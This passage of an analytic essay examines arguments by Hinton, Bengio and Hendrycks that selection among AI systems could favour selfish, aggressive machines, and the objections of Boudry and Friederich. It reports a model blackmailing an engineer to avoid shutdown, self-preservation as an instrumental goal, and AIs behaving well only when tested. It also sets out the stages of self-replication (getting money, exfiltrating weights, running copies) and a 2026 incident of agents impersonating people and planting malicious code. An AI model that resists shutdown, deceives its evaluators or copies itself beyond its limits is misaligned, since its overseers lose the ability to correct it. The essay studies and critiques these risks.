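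Hinton also calls digital minds immortal. He explained why in a public lecture at Cambridge on 25 May 2023, summarised in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). If a computer breaks, its owner can keep the network running by loading the same weights onto another. The low-power alternative would be analog hardware that learns to exploit the quirks of its own components. Its weights would be useless in any other device, so its knowledge would be lost when it broke. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. A new device could learn from the old one only by imitating its outputs, which he compares to education, "a slow and painful process". In his terms, scanning would turn Hanson's lawyer from a mortal mind into an immortal one, at least for as long as somebody kept the file and a machine to run it.

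Hinton soon concluded that digital minds would probably overtake ours. In early May 2023, he thought it "quite conceivable" that humanity was just a passing phase (MIT Technology Review, 2023). By 27 October he was more definite. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* quotes his guess that machines "will take over", though he added that he hoped he was wrong.

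None of this requires natural selection. Turing had made a similar argument around 1951, but Hinton could explain how machines share what they learn and point to systems that already did it.

### A contest for data centres

Hinton discussed selection among AI systems in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford on 19 February 2024. According to Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema* magazine, Hinton argued that once several superintelligences compete, whichever grabs the most resources will become the smartest. He also argued that competition will reward self-preservation, so the most aggressive systems will come out ahead and seek more control. Gardels calls this a "survival-of-the-fittest evolutionary culling".

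Weight sharing means that a system with more computers would become smarter, because it can run more copies, which can learn from more data. Being smarter then helps the system get more computers, so a small difference in self-interest could have a large effect.

To see how large, suppose two systems divide 100 data centres. The slightly more self-interested one starts with 51 and the other with 49. In each round they compete for all 100 again, and each wins a share in proportion to the number it already holds multiplied by its ability. The result depends on how much a system learns from its data centres:

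| Round | Ability doubles when data centres double | Ability doubles when data centres quadruple | Ability stays fixed, with a 4% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 3 | 58 | 53 | 54 |
| 5 | 78 | 58 | 56 |
| 7 | 99 | 66 | 58 |
| 12 | 100 | 99 | 63 |

The figures show the data centres held by the more self-interested system. If its ability grows in proportion to its data centres, it takes nearly all of them in seven rounds. With a fixed advantage of about 4%, as in ordinary selection, it would need 127 rounds to get as far. Even when learning has strongly diminishing returns, it needs only 12.

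Hinton's argument has a weakness, because the same arithmetic magnifies any early lead, whether it came from self-interest, a better engineer or a cheap supply of electricity. A system that cared about people would win just as quickly if it happened to start with 51 data centres. Hinton's conclusion therefore holds only if self-interest gives a system a larger or more reliable advantage than everything else that differs between competitors. Selection also needs a population, but this kind of contest quickly leaves one survivor. It looks more like Bostrom's scenario of a single power that gets far ahead than like a long evolution among many machines.

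At present, managers decide which models run where, and they care about customers and costs, so a network can't take a data centre just because it would benefit from one. Self-interest would help a system get more hardware only if the system controlled money, broke into computers or persuaded people to provide it. Hinton takes the last possibility seriously, and told Thompson in 2025 that language models were already very good at persuading people.

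Lofthouse (2024) reports in *We Might Be Doomed, But It's Not a New Idea* that Hinton warned in the same lecture of superintelligences going up against each other and destroying natural resources. People would then suffer much as wildlife does in a human war, even if none of the machines set out to harm them.

### Whether exact copying helps evolution

Copying and pooled learning make heredity stronger. Von Neumann's machine didn't pass on changes to its body, but people copy a network's learned weights directly, so the copy inherits everything the original learned. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who believed in it before Darwin. Animals inherit hardly anything this way, so a line of networks can change much faster than a line of animals.

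But the same techniques remove variation, which selection also needs. Suppose a thousand copies pool their learning by averaging, and one of them, by accident, becomes a little more inclined to resist shutdown. After averaging, every copy has a thousandth of that change. Critics of Darwin raised a similar problem in the 1860s. Many people then thought that offspring blended their parents' traits, so crossing with ordinary animals would soon dilute a rare improvement. Copies that keep averaging resemble the cells of one body more than a population of rivals, and Shulman's superorganisms keep their members alike on purpose.

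Averaging what the copies learn guards against a mutation in one copy, but it doesn't remove a tendency that all the copies share. If a flaw in the training rewards every copy for staying in operation, that tendency remains at full strength in the average.

Selection could still act between networks that don't pool their learning, such as those of rival companies or copies that different customers adapt. But there are few major companies, and their engineers deliberately redesign each new network. Weight sharing therefore supports Hinton's prediction that machines will overtake us more than his prediction that selection will make them aggressive.

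### Machines that "did not evolve"

Hinton gave the Toronto and Oxford talks under the same title, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* One sentence in the abstract seems to contradict his argument about competition. He writes that digital intelligences are immortal and did not evolve, which should make them "less susceptible to religion and wars". He immediately adds that if a superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people could probably not stop it.

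The two claims are compatible if one is about the past and the other about the future. Machines have no ancestors who fought over territory, so they start without the tribal loyalties those fights produced in us, but they may acquire something similar if they compete with one another. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture*, a news report, blurs this distinction by writing that digital intelligence "does not evolve". The present tense would rule out the contest that Gardels describes in the same lecture. "Did not evolve" would match LeCun and Zador's point, which Hinton accepts as a description of how machines begin.

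Even so, the abstract is probably too hopeful about how machines begin. Networks learn from human writings, which are full of religion and war, so they can imitate the behaviour of evolved creatures without having evolved themselves. Hinton said in the 2024 interview that he didn't see why there shouldn't be religious AIs. In 2025 he gave the example of a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. He said that nobody had trained it to do that and that it had picked up the idea from text on the internet.

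Immortality also gives limited protection. A network loses nothing when one of its computers fails, but its owners can delete every copy or stop running it. Hinton explained in the same interview why an AI agent, meaning a system that acts to achieve goals, would try to prevent this. An agent must be able to form subgoals, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Staying in operation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. Hinton first said that such systems "will get a self-preservation instinct", then corrected himself and said they would figure out the need to preserve themselves. The corrected version is Omohundro's argument, which does not depend on competition.

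It is then unclear how much selection adds. Selection would matter mainly where survival doesn't serve the agent's goal, as with the robot whose goal was to play chess only until noon.

### Bengio's evolutionary pressures

Bengio argues more formally in his post of May 2023, using numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. He calls an AI "potentially rogue" if it is autonomous and could behave in ways that would be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. He assumes that brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build something with the same abilities. He argues that such a machine would surpass us, partly because it could learn from the experience of all its clones. He concludes that once people know how to build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a rogue one.

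Bengio turns to evolution late in the post, after describing simpler routes to disaster. Somebody who wants to kill large numbers of people might build a rogue AI on purpose. A company or an army might build one accidentally by giving a powerful system a goal that leads to harmful subgoals. Bengio then describes evolutionary pressure as "a more subtle process" that makes further dangerous situations possible, and cites Hendrycks's paper on natural selection.

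The variation in this process comes from thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers who alter AI systems' code or instructions. Competing companies and armies keep the versions that perform best, and people share the recipes for building them. Bengio expects autonomous systems to do well because they can act to gather information, learn faster and deceive people more effectively. At first the deception would serve whoever had set the system's goals. If a system later discovered that it could cheat to obtain its reward, its main aim might become to keep running so that it could go on receiving the reward. Bengio compares this to an experiment in which an animal learns to press a lever that directly triggers pleasure in its brain, and keeps pressing it until it dies of hunger.

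This version fits current technology better than a contest between superintelligences, because it doesn't require a machine that can seize hardware. People do the copying and selecting, as they do in Butler's letter, and each has an ordinary reason to prefer the more capable system. Bengio's account of biology is less convincing. He writes that evolution has produced ever more intelligent beings because smarter ones tend to survive and reproduce more. But bacteria thrive without brains, and a trait like intelligence spreads only where it helps survival and reproduction more than it hinders them. His argument about AI doesn't depend on that claim about biology, though, because AI companies and their customers do pay for intelligence.

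It is harder to argue that selection would lead to deception, because customers may want a system that deceives their competitors but not one that deceives the customers themselves. Selection would favour systems that deceive their own customers only if the customers couldn't detect it, or if both kinds of deception came from the same ability and the benefits outweighed the harm.

Part of the danger Bengio describes comes from the number of attempts, even without selection. Suppose a million people each alter a system once, and each alteration has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a rogue AI. The chance that at least one person produces a rogue AI is 63%, even if nobody copies anybody else's version. Selection would raise that chance if rogue systems resembled popular ones, because people would then mostly alter systems that were already close to dangerous.

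Bengio agrees with LeCun and Zador about where survival instincts come from. He writes that animals without a strong enough instinct died out, and that the instinct was tolerable because no single animal had massive destructive power. He concludes that engineers should never design such an instinct into a machine. The safest AI, he thinks, would have no goals of its own and would only help scientists understand the world.

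He also proposes ways to limit the competition. Governments could ban autonomous systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Rival countries would have a reason to agree, since a rogue AI would threaten all of them. In the longer run, he hopes AI systems that study economics might help design an economy that depends less on competition and profit.

Unlike Bostrom in 2004, Bengio doesn't want a single power to control evolution. He cites a later paper by Bostrom when discussing a global dictatorship that watches every citizen, and argues that such a government would be too busy keeping its power to prevent rogue AIs. That is a reasonable worry about a dictatorship, but some authority would still have to enforce the ban on autonomous systems everywhere, and he leaves open how it could do so without watching people closely.

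### Whether to welcome successors

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not resist it. His forecast is close to Hinton's guess that humanity is a passing stage, but he is much happier about the prospect than Hinton, who hopes he is wrong.

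According to a Financial Times column on the Romanes Lecture, Hinton also rejected the idea, which the column describes as common in some West Coast tech circles, that it is somehow "racist" to keep putting our own species ahead of electronic intelligence. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, from 2026, he nevertheless says he believes that AI models are already conscious, partly because researchers describe chatbots as "aware" that they are being tested. Critics reply that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything.

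If Hinton is right about consciousness, the machines that succeed us would be conscious, unlike those George Eliot imagined. That would remove one objection to Sutton's view that we should welcome them. But if they got their place by being aggressive, as Hinton fears, they might still be cruel to one another and to us. Sutton's welcome is easier to share if people choose what the successors will be like than if competition for data centres decides it.

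### Mothers and babies

In August 2025 Hinton began to argue that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". In the interview with Zhao that December, he said that a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said that a great deal of evolution went into making this work. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares about it. Hinton wants superintelligent machines to feel the same way about people. "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother," he said, and he expected the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea.

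He thinks this care would last even if the machine could rewrite its own code. Most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts, although life would be easier without them, because their babies would suffer. A machine that cared about people would refuse for the same reason. This is a good argument, but it covers only changes that the machine makes deliberately. Selection would still make caring machines rarer if machines that care less left more copies, even if no machine chose to care less.

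Real mothers didn't face this problem, because caring for a baby spreads the mother's genes. A rule named after the biologist William Hamilton states when selection favours helping a relative:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is what the helper loses by helping and *b* is what the relative gains, both measured in offspring, and *r* is the fraction of genes the two share by descent. A mother and child share half. If her care means she has one fewer child later but saves three, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1, so the instinct spreads. A machine shares no genes with the humans it looks after, so *r* is zero, and selection among machines would work against any care for which *c* is above zero. Humans in Hinton's picture are like cuckoo chicks, which reed warblers sometimes raise because they can't tell them from their own. Where cuckoos are common, selection favours warblers that throw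 out strange eggs.

People could change this by copying only the machines that care for humans, just as breeders kept the gentler dogs. This would work only while people still did the selecting and could tell real care from a good imitation. Hinton also expects caring machines to restrain the others, because he thinks only other AI mothers could control a rogue one. That might hold if the caring machines had most of the resources from the start, because the early leader tends to win a contest like the one over data centres.

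It is unclear how to create such an instinct. In the 2024 interview Hinton thought developers could make a model empathetic by training it on data that shows empathy. In 2026 he asked whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Choosing the data carefully might well help at the start, but a mother's care comes from more than what she has read, and the hormones Hinton mentions have no obvious counterpart in a network.

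Under his proposal, humans would also give up more control than the comparison suggests. A baby can get food and comfort by crying, but it can't choose where to live or refuse medicine. Babies eventually grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas Hinton doesn't expect humans ever to catch up with the machines. Butler thought domesticated humans would be comfortable and still called for war, so he would probably have objected to this arrangement too.

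### Economic competition as the designer

By 2026 Hinton was applying the evolutionary argument to companies. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a talk he gave in New York in late May. Hinton traced human tribalism to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps, which made our ancestors loyal to their own group and "extremely nasty to the other tribe". He said that companies are now racing to build the smartest possible AI, and that he doesn't expect the results to be nice to us. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design* excerpts a podcast interview from around the same time, in which he said that people should be doing "intelligent design of these beings" and not leaving it to the "invisible hand" of economic competition. He borrowed the first phrase from opponents of Darwin, who believe that a designer made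 living things, and the second from the economist Adam Smith.

This version avoids some problems of the Romanes Lecture because companies do the copying and customers reward them, so no machine has to want or take anything. It is also close to Darwin's unconscious selection. Hinton told Fortune that for company owners, short-term profits drive the research, while the researchers follow their curiosity. If so, hardly anyone involved is choosing what kind of beings AI systems will become.

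The comparison with chimps is loose, however. Hostility to outsiders spread because it helped a band defeat its neighbours, but a company whose chatbot was hostile to customers would usually lose business. Competition for intelligence seems more likely to produce indifference than malice. Companies will tend not to make a system care about people if doing so slows it down or uses up researchers' time, though if customers prefer a caring system, companies will try to provide one, or at least one that seems caring. The comparison fits armies much better, since they might select for hostility directly.

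Hinton's remedy is to spend more on making systems care, which he said receives almost no resources. He also said that a company interested in humanity's future might make "lots and lots of bets" to try to develop better beings, instead of putting everything into one huge computer. This keeps the variety that evolution works on but changes who selects and for what. A company that pays for this alone has the same problem as the fish farmer who runs a filter while his neighbours pollute, so Hinton's proposal seems to need something like Bengio's regulation.

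Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of claims about AI, answered Hinton within days. In the passages Lichtenberg quotes, Marcus denies that researchers are creating beings. He writes that they are creating "interactive fiction", which predicts the language of real beings, and that "Hinton should know better".

Marcus may be right about this, but that would not refute the argument from competition. Spiegelman's RNA molecules were not beings in Hinton's sense, and selection changed them anyway. If companies keep copying systems that ignore human interests, those systems can do harm whether or not they experience anything. Marcus's objection is stronger against the idea of maternal instincts. A mother's care is reliable because she feels it in many situations that nobody planned for. A system that only writes what a caring person would write might stop doing so in a situation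 unlike any in its training data.

### What they took from earlier writers

The pioneers have rarely presented their arguments as part of an older tradition. LeCun and Zador's article mentions Asimov, *The Terminator* and HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but not Butler, Hanson, Bostrom or Alexander. Bengio cites Bostrom only in connection with surveillance and takes the evolutionary argument from Hendrycks. Bengio also thanks Hinton for comments on a draft, so Hinton probably knew that argument by May 2023, nine months before the Romanes Lecture.

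Hinton names no predecessors in his abstracts, but in the 2024 interview he credited von Neumann and Turing with realising in the 1950s that a powerful computer might imitate the brain. He regretted that both had died young. He was talking about the origins of neural networks, although von Neumann had also designed a machine that could reproduce, and Turing had cited *Erewhon* on machines taking control.

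## Whether selection acts on AI systems: the claim, its critics and the evidence, 2023–2026

The evolutionary argument that Bengio cites comes from Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. He published "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Some of his premises can be checked, because he was writing about a kind of system that already existed and that developers were copying in large numbers, whereas Butler and Bostrom had to imagine the populations they wrote about.

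### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish machines

Hendrycks claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential future AI systems will probably be selfish.

He first argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. He expects many different AI systems, because armies, companies and individuals want different things and will adapt systems to suit themselves. Heredity, which he calls retention, occurs when developers copy a system, modify it or train a new one to imitate it. It occurs even when they start from scratch, because they reuse the designs and data that worked last time. Finally, people adopt some systems more than others.

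To predict how AI systems will change, Hendrycks lists traits that could help them spread. One is being useful. Another is merely seeming useful, since people who reward a system for answers they believe will also reward it for repeating their mistakes. He also suggests that an AI so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off.

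In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have every option the law-abiding agents have, plus a few profitable illegal ones. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally win. That seems right if they accurately judge the risk of getting caught. Otherwise, a single scandal could cost the rival more than it ever gained.

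Hendrycks also sees a trend in the history of the field, with developers gaining performance at each step and losing some understanding of what they had built. Engineers could inspect the rules that the chess program Deep Blue followed in 1997. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and language models picked up abilities that their makers had neither planned nor predicted. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency to compete, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

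Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, regardless of what, if anything, the system intends. By this definition, an AI that takes over a clerk's work and leaves the clerk unemployed has often behaved selfishly. So has a chatbot whose charm makes its users unwilling to give it up, and so did the tractors that replaced horses. The definition makes his forecast easier to fulfil but also less alarming, because a system that is selfish in this sense need not resist anyone.

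The catastrophe he fears also requires systems that hide what they are doing from people who would stop them. He argues separately that societies have punished cheats for thousands of generations without eliminating cheating, because cheats behave well when others are watching. Volkswagen sold cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. An AI that could recognise a test might do the same, and testing would then fail to remove it.

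### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that share blood with hungry companions, and humans who help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they offer people little protection from AI.

Some animals help those who are likely to return the favour. This *reciprocity* would protect people only while they had something to offer. Once AIs were much better at everything, he argues, they would have as little reason to cooperate with us as we have to cooperate with ravens. Two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at every task, but as in Hanson's economy of copied minds, the gain might not cover the cost of feeding a person.

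*Kin selection* favours helping relatives, according to Hamilton's rule. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. AIs resemble one another much more than they resemble us, so kin selection might lead them to favour one another over people. Selection between groups has a similar drawback. A group of AIs would do better without human members who slowed it down, and might treat outsiders as Hinton's bands of chimps did.

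Experiments with robots support part of this. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots whose simple neural networks mutated at random. Within a few hundred generations of selection, robots evolved sophisticated strategies for hunting and escaping, as well as cooperation and even altruism. So selection among machines doesn't always make them selfish towards each other. But the robots' altruism gives no reason to expect altruism towards people, which is what Hendrycks doubts.

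Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent machines would be more moral. They would be good for humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs would act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to risk the future on all three being true. An AI convinced that it should maximise total pleasure, for example, might decide that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with happier digital minds.

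### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, so each covers gaps in the others. Developers could give an AI a "moral parliament", in which simulated delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote on what the AI should do. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions before the AI takes them. Tools that inspect a network's internal workings might reveal plans it conceals in tests.

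He also proposes a "Leviathan", named after Hobbes's state, in which many AIs band together with human help to restrain any AI that tries to seize power. The proposal resembles Hinton's later idea that only other AI mothers could control a rogue one. Hendrycks acknowledges that the Leviathan would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and that collusion among its members against people would be catastrophic.

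He concludes by calling for more safety research and for unprecedented cooperation between companies and countries to remove the pressure to compete. He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, since rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. By his reasoning, cooperation matters most, because if competition continued, developers who left out the conscience or the parliament might gain an advantage, and their systems would become more common.

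### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, copying is accurate but not perfect, variations are mostly small and blind, offspring inherit only from their parents, and an organism's success depends on its own features rather than on luck. Other populations meet Lewontin's conditions but fit this description less closely.

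AI systems differ greatly from standard cases of natural selection. Engineers design the variations, and companies borrow ideas from competitors, so a new system may inherit from many earlier ones. Most importantly, people choose which systems to continue.

For this reason Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems with domesticated animals. They count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems fully met this criterion when the two philosophers were writing. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army might deliberately select the most lethal ones, but they will tend to have the traits their breeders want.

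On this view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI systems undergo it in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, but he then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection.

Hendrycks had already answered part of this objection in an appendix to his paper. He writes that the people officially in charge often have little real choice, because a company that prefers a safer but weaker system loses to its rivals. If competition determines what people select, he sees no use in distinguishing artificial selection from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the kind of AI we should expect depends crucially on that distinction.

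They are right about that, but Hendrycks also has a point. Competition makes companies sell what customers will buy. Whether this favours selfish systems depends on what customers can observe and who suffers the harm. Even if individual companies have as little freedom as Hendrycks says, the market may still reward obedient systems.

Boudry and Friederich support their optimism with the history of two other risky technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed poor security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would gradually erode safety.

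Airline passengers are on board when the plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to pay for safety. People who live near a reactor may not be its customers, and their protection comes largely from strict regulation. Many possible harms from AI would likewise fall on people who neither bought nor used the system. In such cases customers have little more reason to demand safety than Alexander's fish farmers had to run their filters. The nuclear comparison is therefore a better argument for regulation than for confidence in markets.

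Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aeroplanes. A general AI system could do harm in ways that nobody has listed, whereas a reactor can fail in a fairly small number of well-understood ways. Engineers also understand the inside of a neural network less well than the inside of an aeroplane. But breeders selected for the traits they wanted for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, even though they occasionally got a poisonous potato.

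### How often the breeder has to notice

Part of this dispute comes down to how reliably developers notice a bad trait. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmful trait makes a system 5% more popular, so that people would copy it 5% more often than a harmless one. Developers detect the trait in a fraction *d* of the systems that have it and withdraw those systems before anyone copies them. In each generation, the number of harmful systems relative to harmless ones changes by a factor of

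1.05 × (1 − *d*)

The trait becomes rarer if *d*, the share of cases developers catch, is above 4.8%. Developers can miss it 19 times out of 20 and still gradually eliminate it. If the trait made a system twice as popular, they would have to catch more than half of the cases. This supports Boudry and Friederich, because a breeder doesn't need to be especially watchful to eliminate a trait that gives only a small advantage.

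But detection also selects for whatever is hard to detect. Suppose one system in a million has a version of the 5% trait that developers catch only 1% of the time. Relative to harmless systems, these systems multiply by 1.05 × 0.99 each generation, an increase of about 4%, and they become equally common after about 357 generations. That takes 89 years if developers release four generations a year, which leaves plenty of time to improve their tests, but less than a year if a generation lasts a day.

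Boudry and Friederich also argue that deception can't explain where an AI's selfishness came from, because a system that hides its selfishness from its developers in order to survive must already be selfish. In a truly Darwinian explanation, they argue, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without provoking an effective response from the developers, and nobody has given a compelling reason to expect that. This is a fair criticism of the claim that selection creates deceptive AIs. It is less reassuring if training sometimes produces them by accident, because selection then needs only to preserve them.

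The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied, the systems would have "gone feral", as farm animals do when they escape and breed on their own. Blind selection could then favour systems that survive, gather resources and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent machines might avoid blind selection by planning their own evolution, though this wouldn't give people any more control over them.

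### Family trees of models

Open models offer the best evidence on heredity and variation, because developers publish them and often record which earlier model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Developers made many of these models by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.

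One family tree starts with a language model from IBM, which had eighteen direct descendants when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. Five were fine-tuned versions, and the others were compressed to need less memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, but the family already included 147 models across five generations.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the descriptive labels attached to each model, such as its licence, its languages and the task it performs. Models from the same family had much more similar labels than models picked at random, which is what heredity would produce. But fine-tuned siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, whereas random mutation would leave them closer to their parent than to each other.

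An example shows why. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten of them at random. Each child then differs from its parent in ten traits, but two siblings differ in about nineteen, because they have mostly changed different ones. Now suppose every child changes the same ten traits in the same way, plus two more at random. Each child then differs from its parent in twelve traits, but two siblings differ in only about four. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations in these families are fast and have a direction.

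They found several such directions. Fine-tuned models tend to support fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English. Documentation shrinks to about half its length, and in about 30% of derived models it includes a phrase showing that software wrote part of it. Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases of inheritance, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence. This is a bad sign for plans to control AI by attaching conditions to a model, since those conditions may disappear after a few rounds of copying.

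These trends need not result from selection. Suppose 50 models have restrictive licences and 50 have permissive ones, and every model has exactly one child. If a fifth of the developers who start from a restrictive model switch to a permissive licence, and nobody switches the other way, the next generation has 40 restrictive models and 60 permissive ones. The population has changed even though both types had the same number of children. In George Price's equation, the covariance measures selection, while a second term, which the simplified form leaves out, accounts for changes like this one by measuring how far offspring differ on average from their parents.

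The study mainly shows the kind of change that Price's second term measures. It would show selection on licences only if it found that permissively licensed models have more descendants because of their licences. Its results therefore fit Boudry and Friederich's account well. Most of the change happens when people alter a model, before anyone decides whether to copy the result.

Labels also reveal little about behaviour, since a model could have the same licence as its parent but be less honest. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines descent more directly, by the network's weights. In its model trees, each child starts with its parent's weights, and a developer then trains it on one further task. This is heredity in a strong sense, because the child inherits everything its parent had learned. If a parent flatters its users, its children will probably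 do so too unless the extra training changes this. Nobody has yet measured such traits in anywhere near 1.86 million models.

### Which models people keep

The IBM family also shows differences in reproduction, since sixteen of the eighteen children left no descendants. But for selection to occur, a trait must also be part of the reason some variants leave more copies, according to the more exact version of the conditions that Hendrycks takes from Godfrey-Smith. A model might have many descendants because it is honest, because it is small enough to run on a cheap computer, or because a famous company released it at a good time.

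The same difficulty arises with the best-known commercial models, which companies replace every few months. A company usually replaces its own model with one that its engineers have deliberately redesigned, whether or not the old one was losing customers. This turnover resembles very rapid selection, but it shows strong demand for capability and provides little evidence about selfishness.

The dispute over GPT-4o comes closer to what Hendrycks had in mind. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Users who had become attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company also made GPT-5's manner warmer. Hendrycks had predicted two years earlier that people who relied on AIs for companionship would resist having them switched off.

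In this case a trait helped a model to survive, and its successor acquired something similar. The model didn't have to want this, just as spaniels didn't have to want appealing ears to be bred for them. The campaign shows that users can select for traits that developers might prefer to remove. But OpenAI controlled the decision throughout, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. The campaign delayed the retirement by only about six months.

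### Copying without human help

AI systems would have to reproduce without permission before they could go feral. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how close they are. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

The tests come largely from *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. Black, Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into stages. A model has to obtain money or computing power, get its own weights out of the developer's systems, start a copy on another machine, and keep that copy running. The five leading models in the original trial completed many of the component tasks but did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

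AISI tests the components separately, in a sealed environment and where possible with simulated banks and cloud providers, so a 60% success rate is limited evidence of what models can do in the real world. AISI also says the improvements appear only in controlled, simplified settings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggle to gain and keep access to new computers.

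A model that can complete each of the four stages separately may still fail to sustain a population of copies. Suppose it completes each stage 60% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes all four in 13% of attempts. The population grows only if each copy produces more than one further copy, on average, before somebody deletes it. If a copy has time for five attempts, it produces an average of 0.65 copies and the population dies out. At 80% for each stage, it completes all four in 41% of attempts and produces about two copies, so the population roughly doubles every generation. These figures are invented, but they show how a moderate improvement at each stage can turn a shrinking population into a growing one. A low rate of success in the real world would therefore offer only limited reassurance.

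Later evidence suggests that this ability has continued to improve. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports a 2026 test by Palisade Research in which some models, when told to, copied themselves across a network with planted weaknesses, though outside experts doubted that this would work on a monitored network. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic said in October 2026 that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Small models matter here because they are easier to move and run, and few people monitor such devices.

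Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers self-replicating AI a less novel threat than it seems. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without evolving into anything like an animal. One reason, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that most viruses copy themselves with no source of variation. A model that copied its weights exactly would have the same limitation, though it could still do a great deal of damage. The limitation would not apply to a model that could retrain itself or rewrite the instructions it passes on. A test of self-replication alone doesn't show whether a model can do either.

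### Agents outside their limits

AISI's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence that models were spontaneously trying to replicate. The following summer, agents took other actions that nobody had authorised. AISI established in July 2026 that these were sustained and directed at real people and organisations. Its security team had noticed unusual outgoing data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

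The incident shows that agents can ignore the limits people set for them, but it isn't evidence of natural selection. Selection would require that earlier systems varied in their tendency to break limits, and that those with a stronger tendency left more copies because of it. A simpler explanation is that developers train agents to complete difficult tasks, and an agent good at this may use any method that seems likely to work, as the chess robot does when it resists the technician. Training may also have rewarded similar behaviour without anyone noticing, which again requires no selection among systems.

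Better evidence would have to distinguish between these explanations. If agents broke limits only when this helped with their task, pursuit of a goal would be enough to explain it. Selection would become more plausible if agents tried to keep running after finishing their task, and if this tendency grew stronger over several generations in which developers had kept the more persistent systems. Even then, an agent might be imitating stories about machines that resist being shut down. Researchers would need to test how the behaviour of models differs from that of their ancestors, as Laufer and colleagues did for licences.

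Incidents like this could still lead to selection later. If a company learned that its most successful agents also broke rules most often, it could discard them or build the next version from them. Its choice would depend on how much money their success earned and how much their rule-breaking cost.

### Breeders and ecosystems

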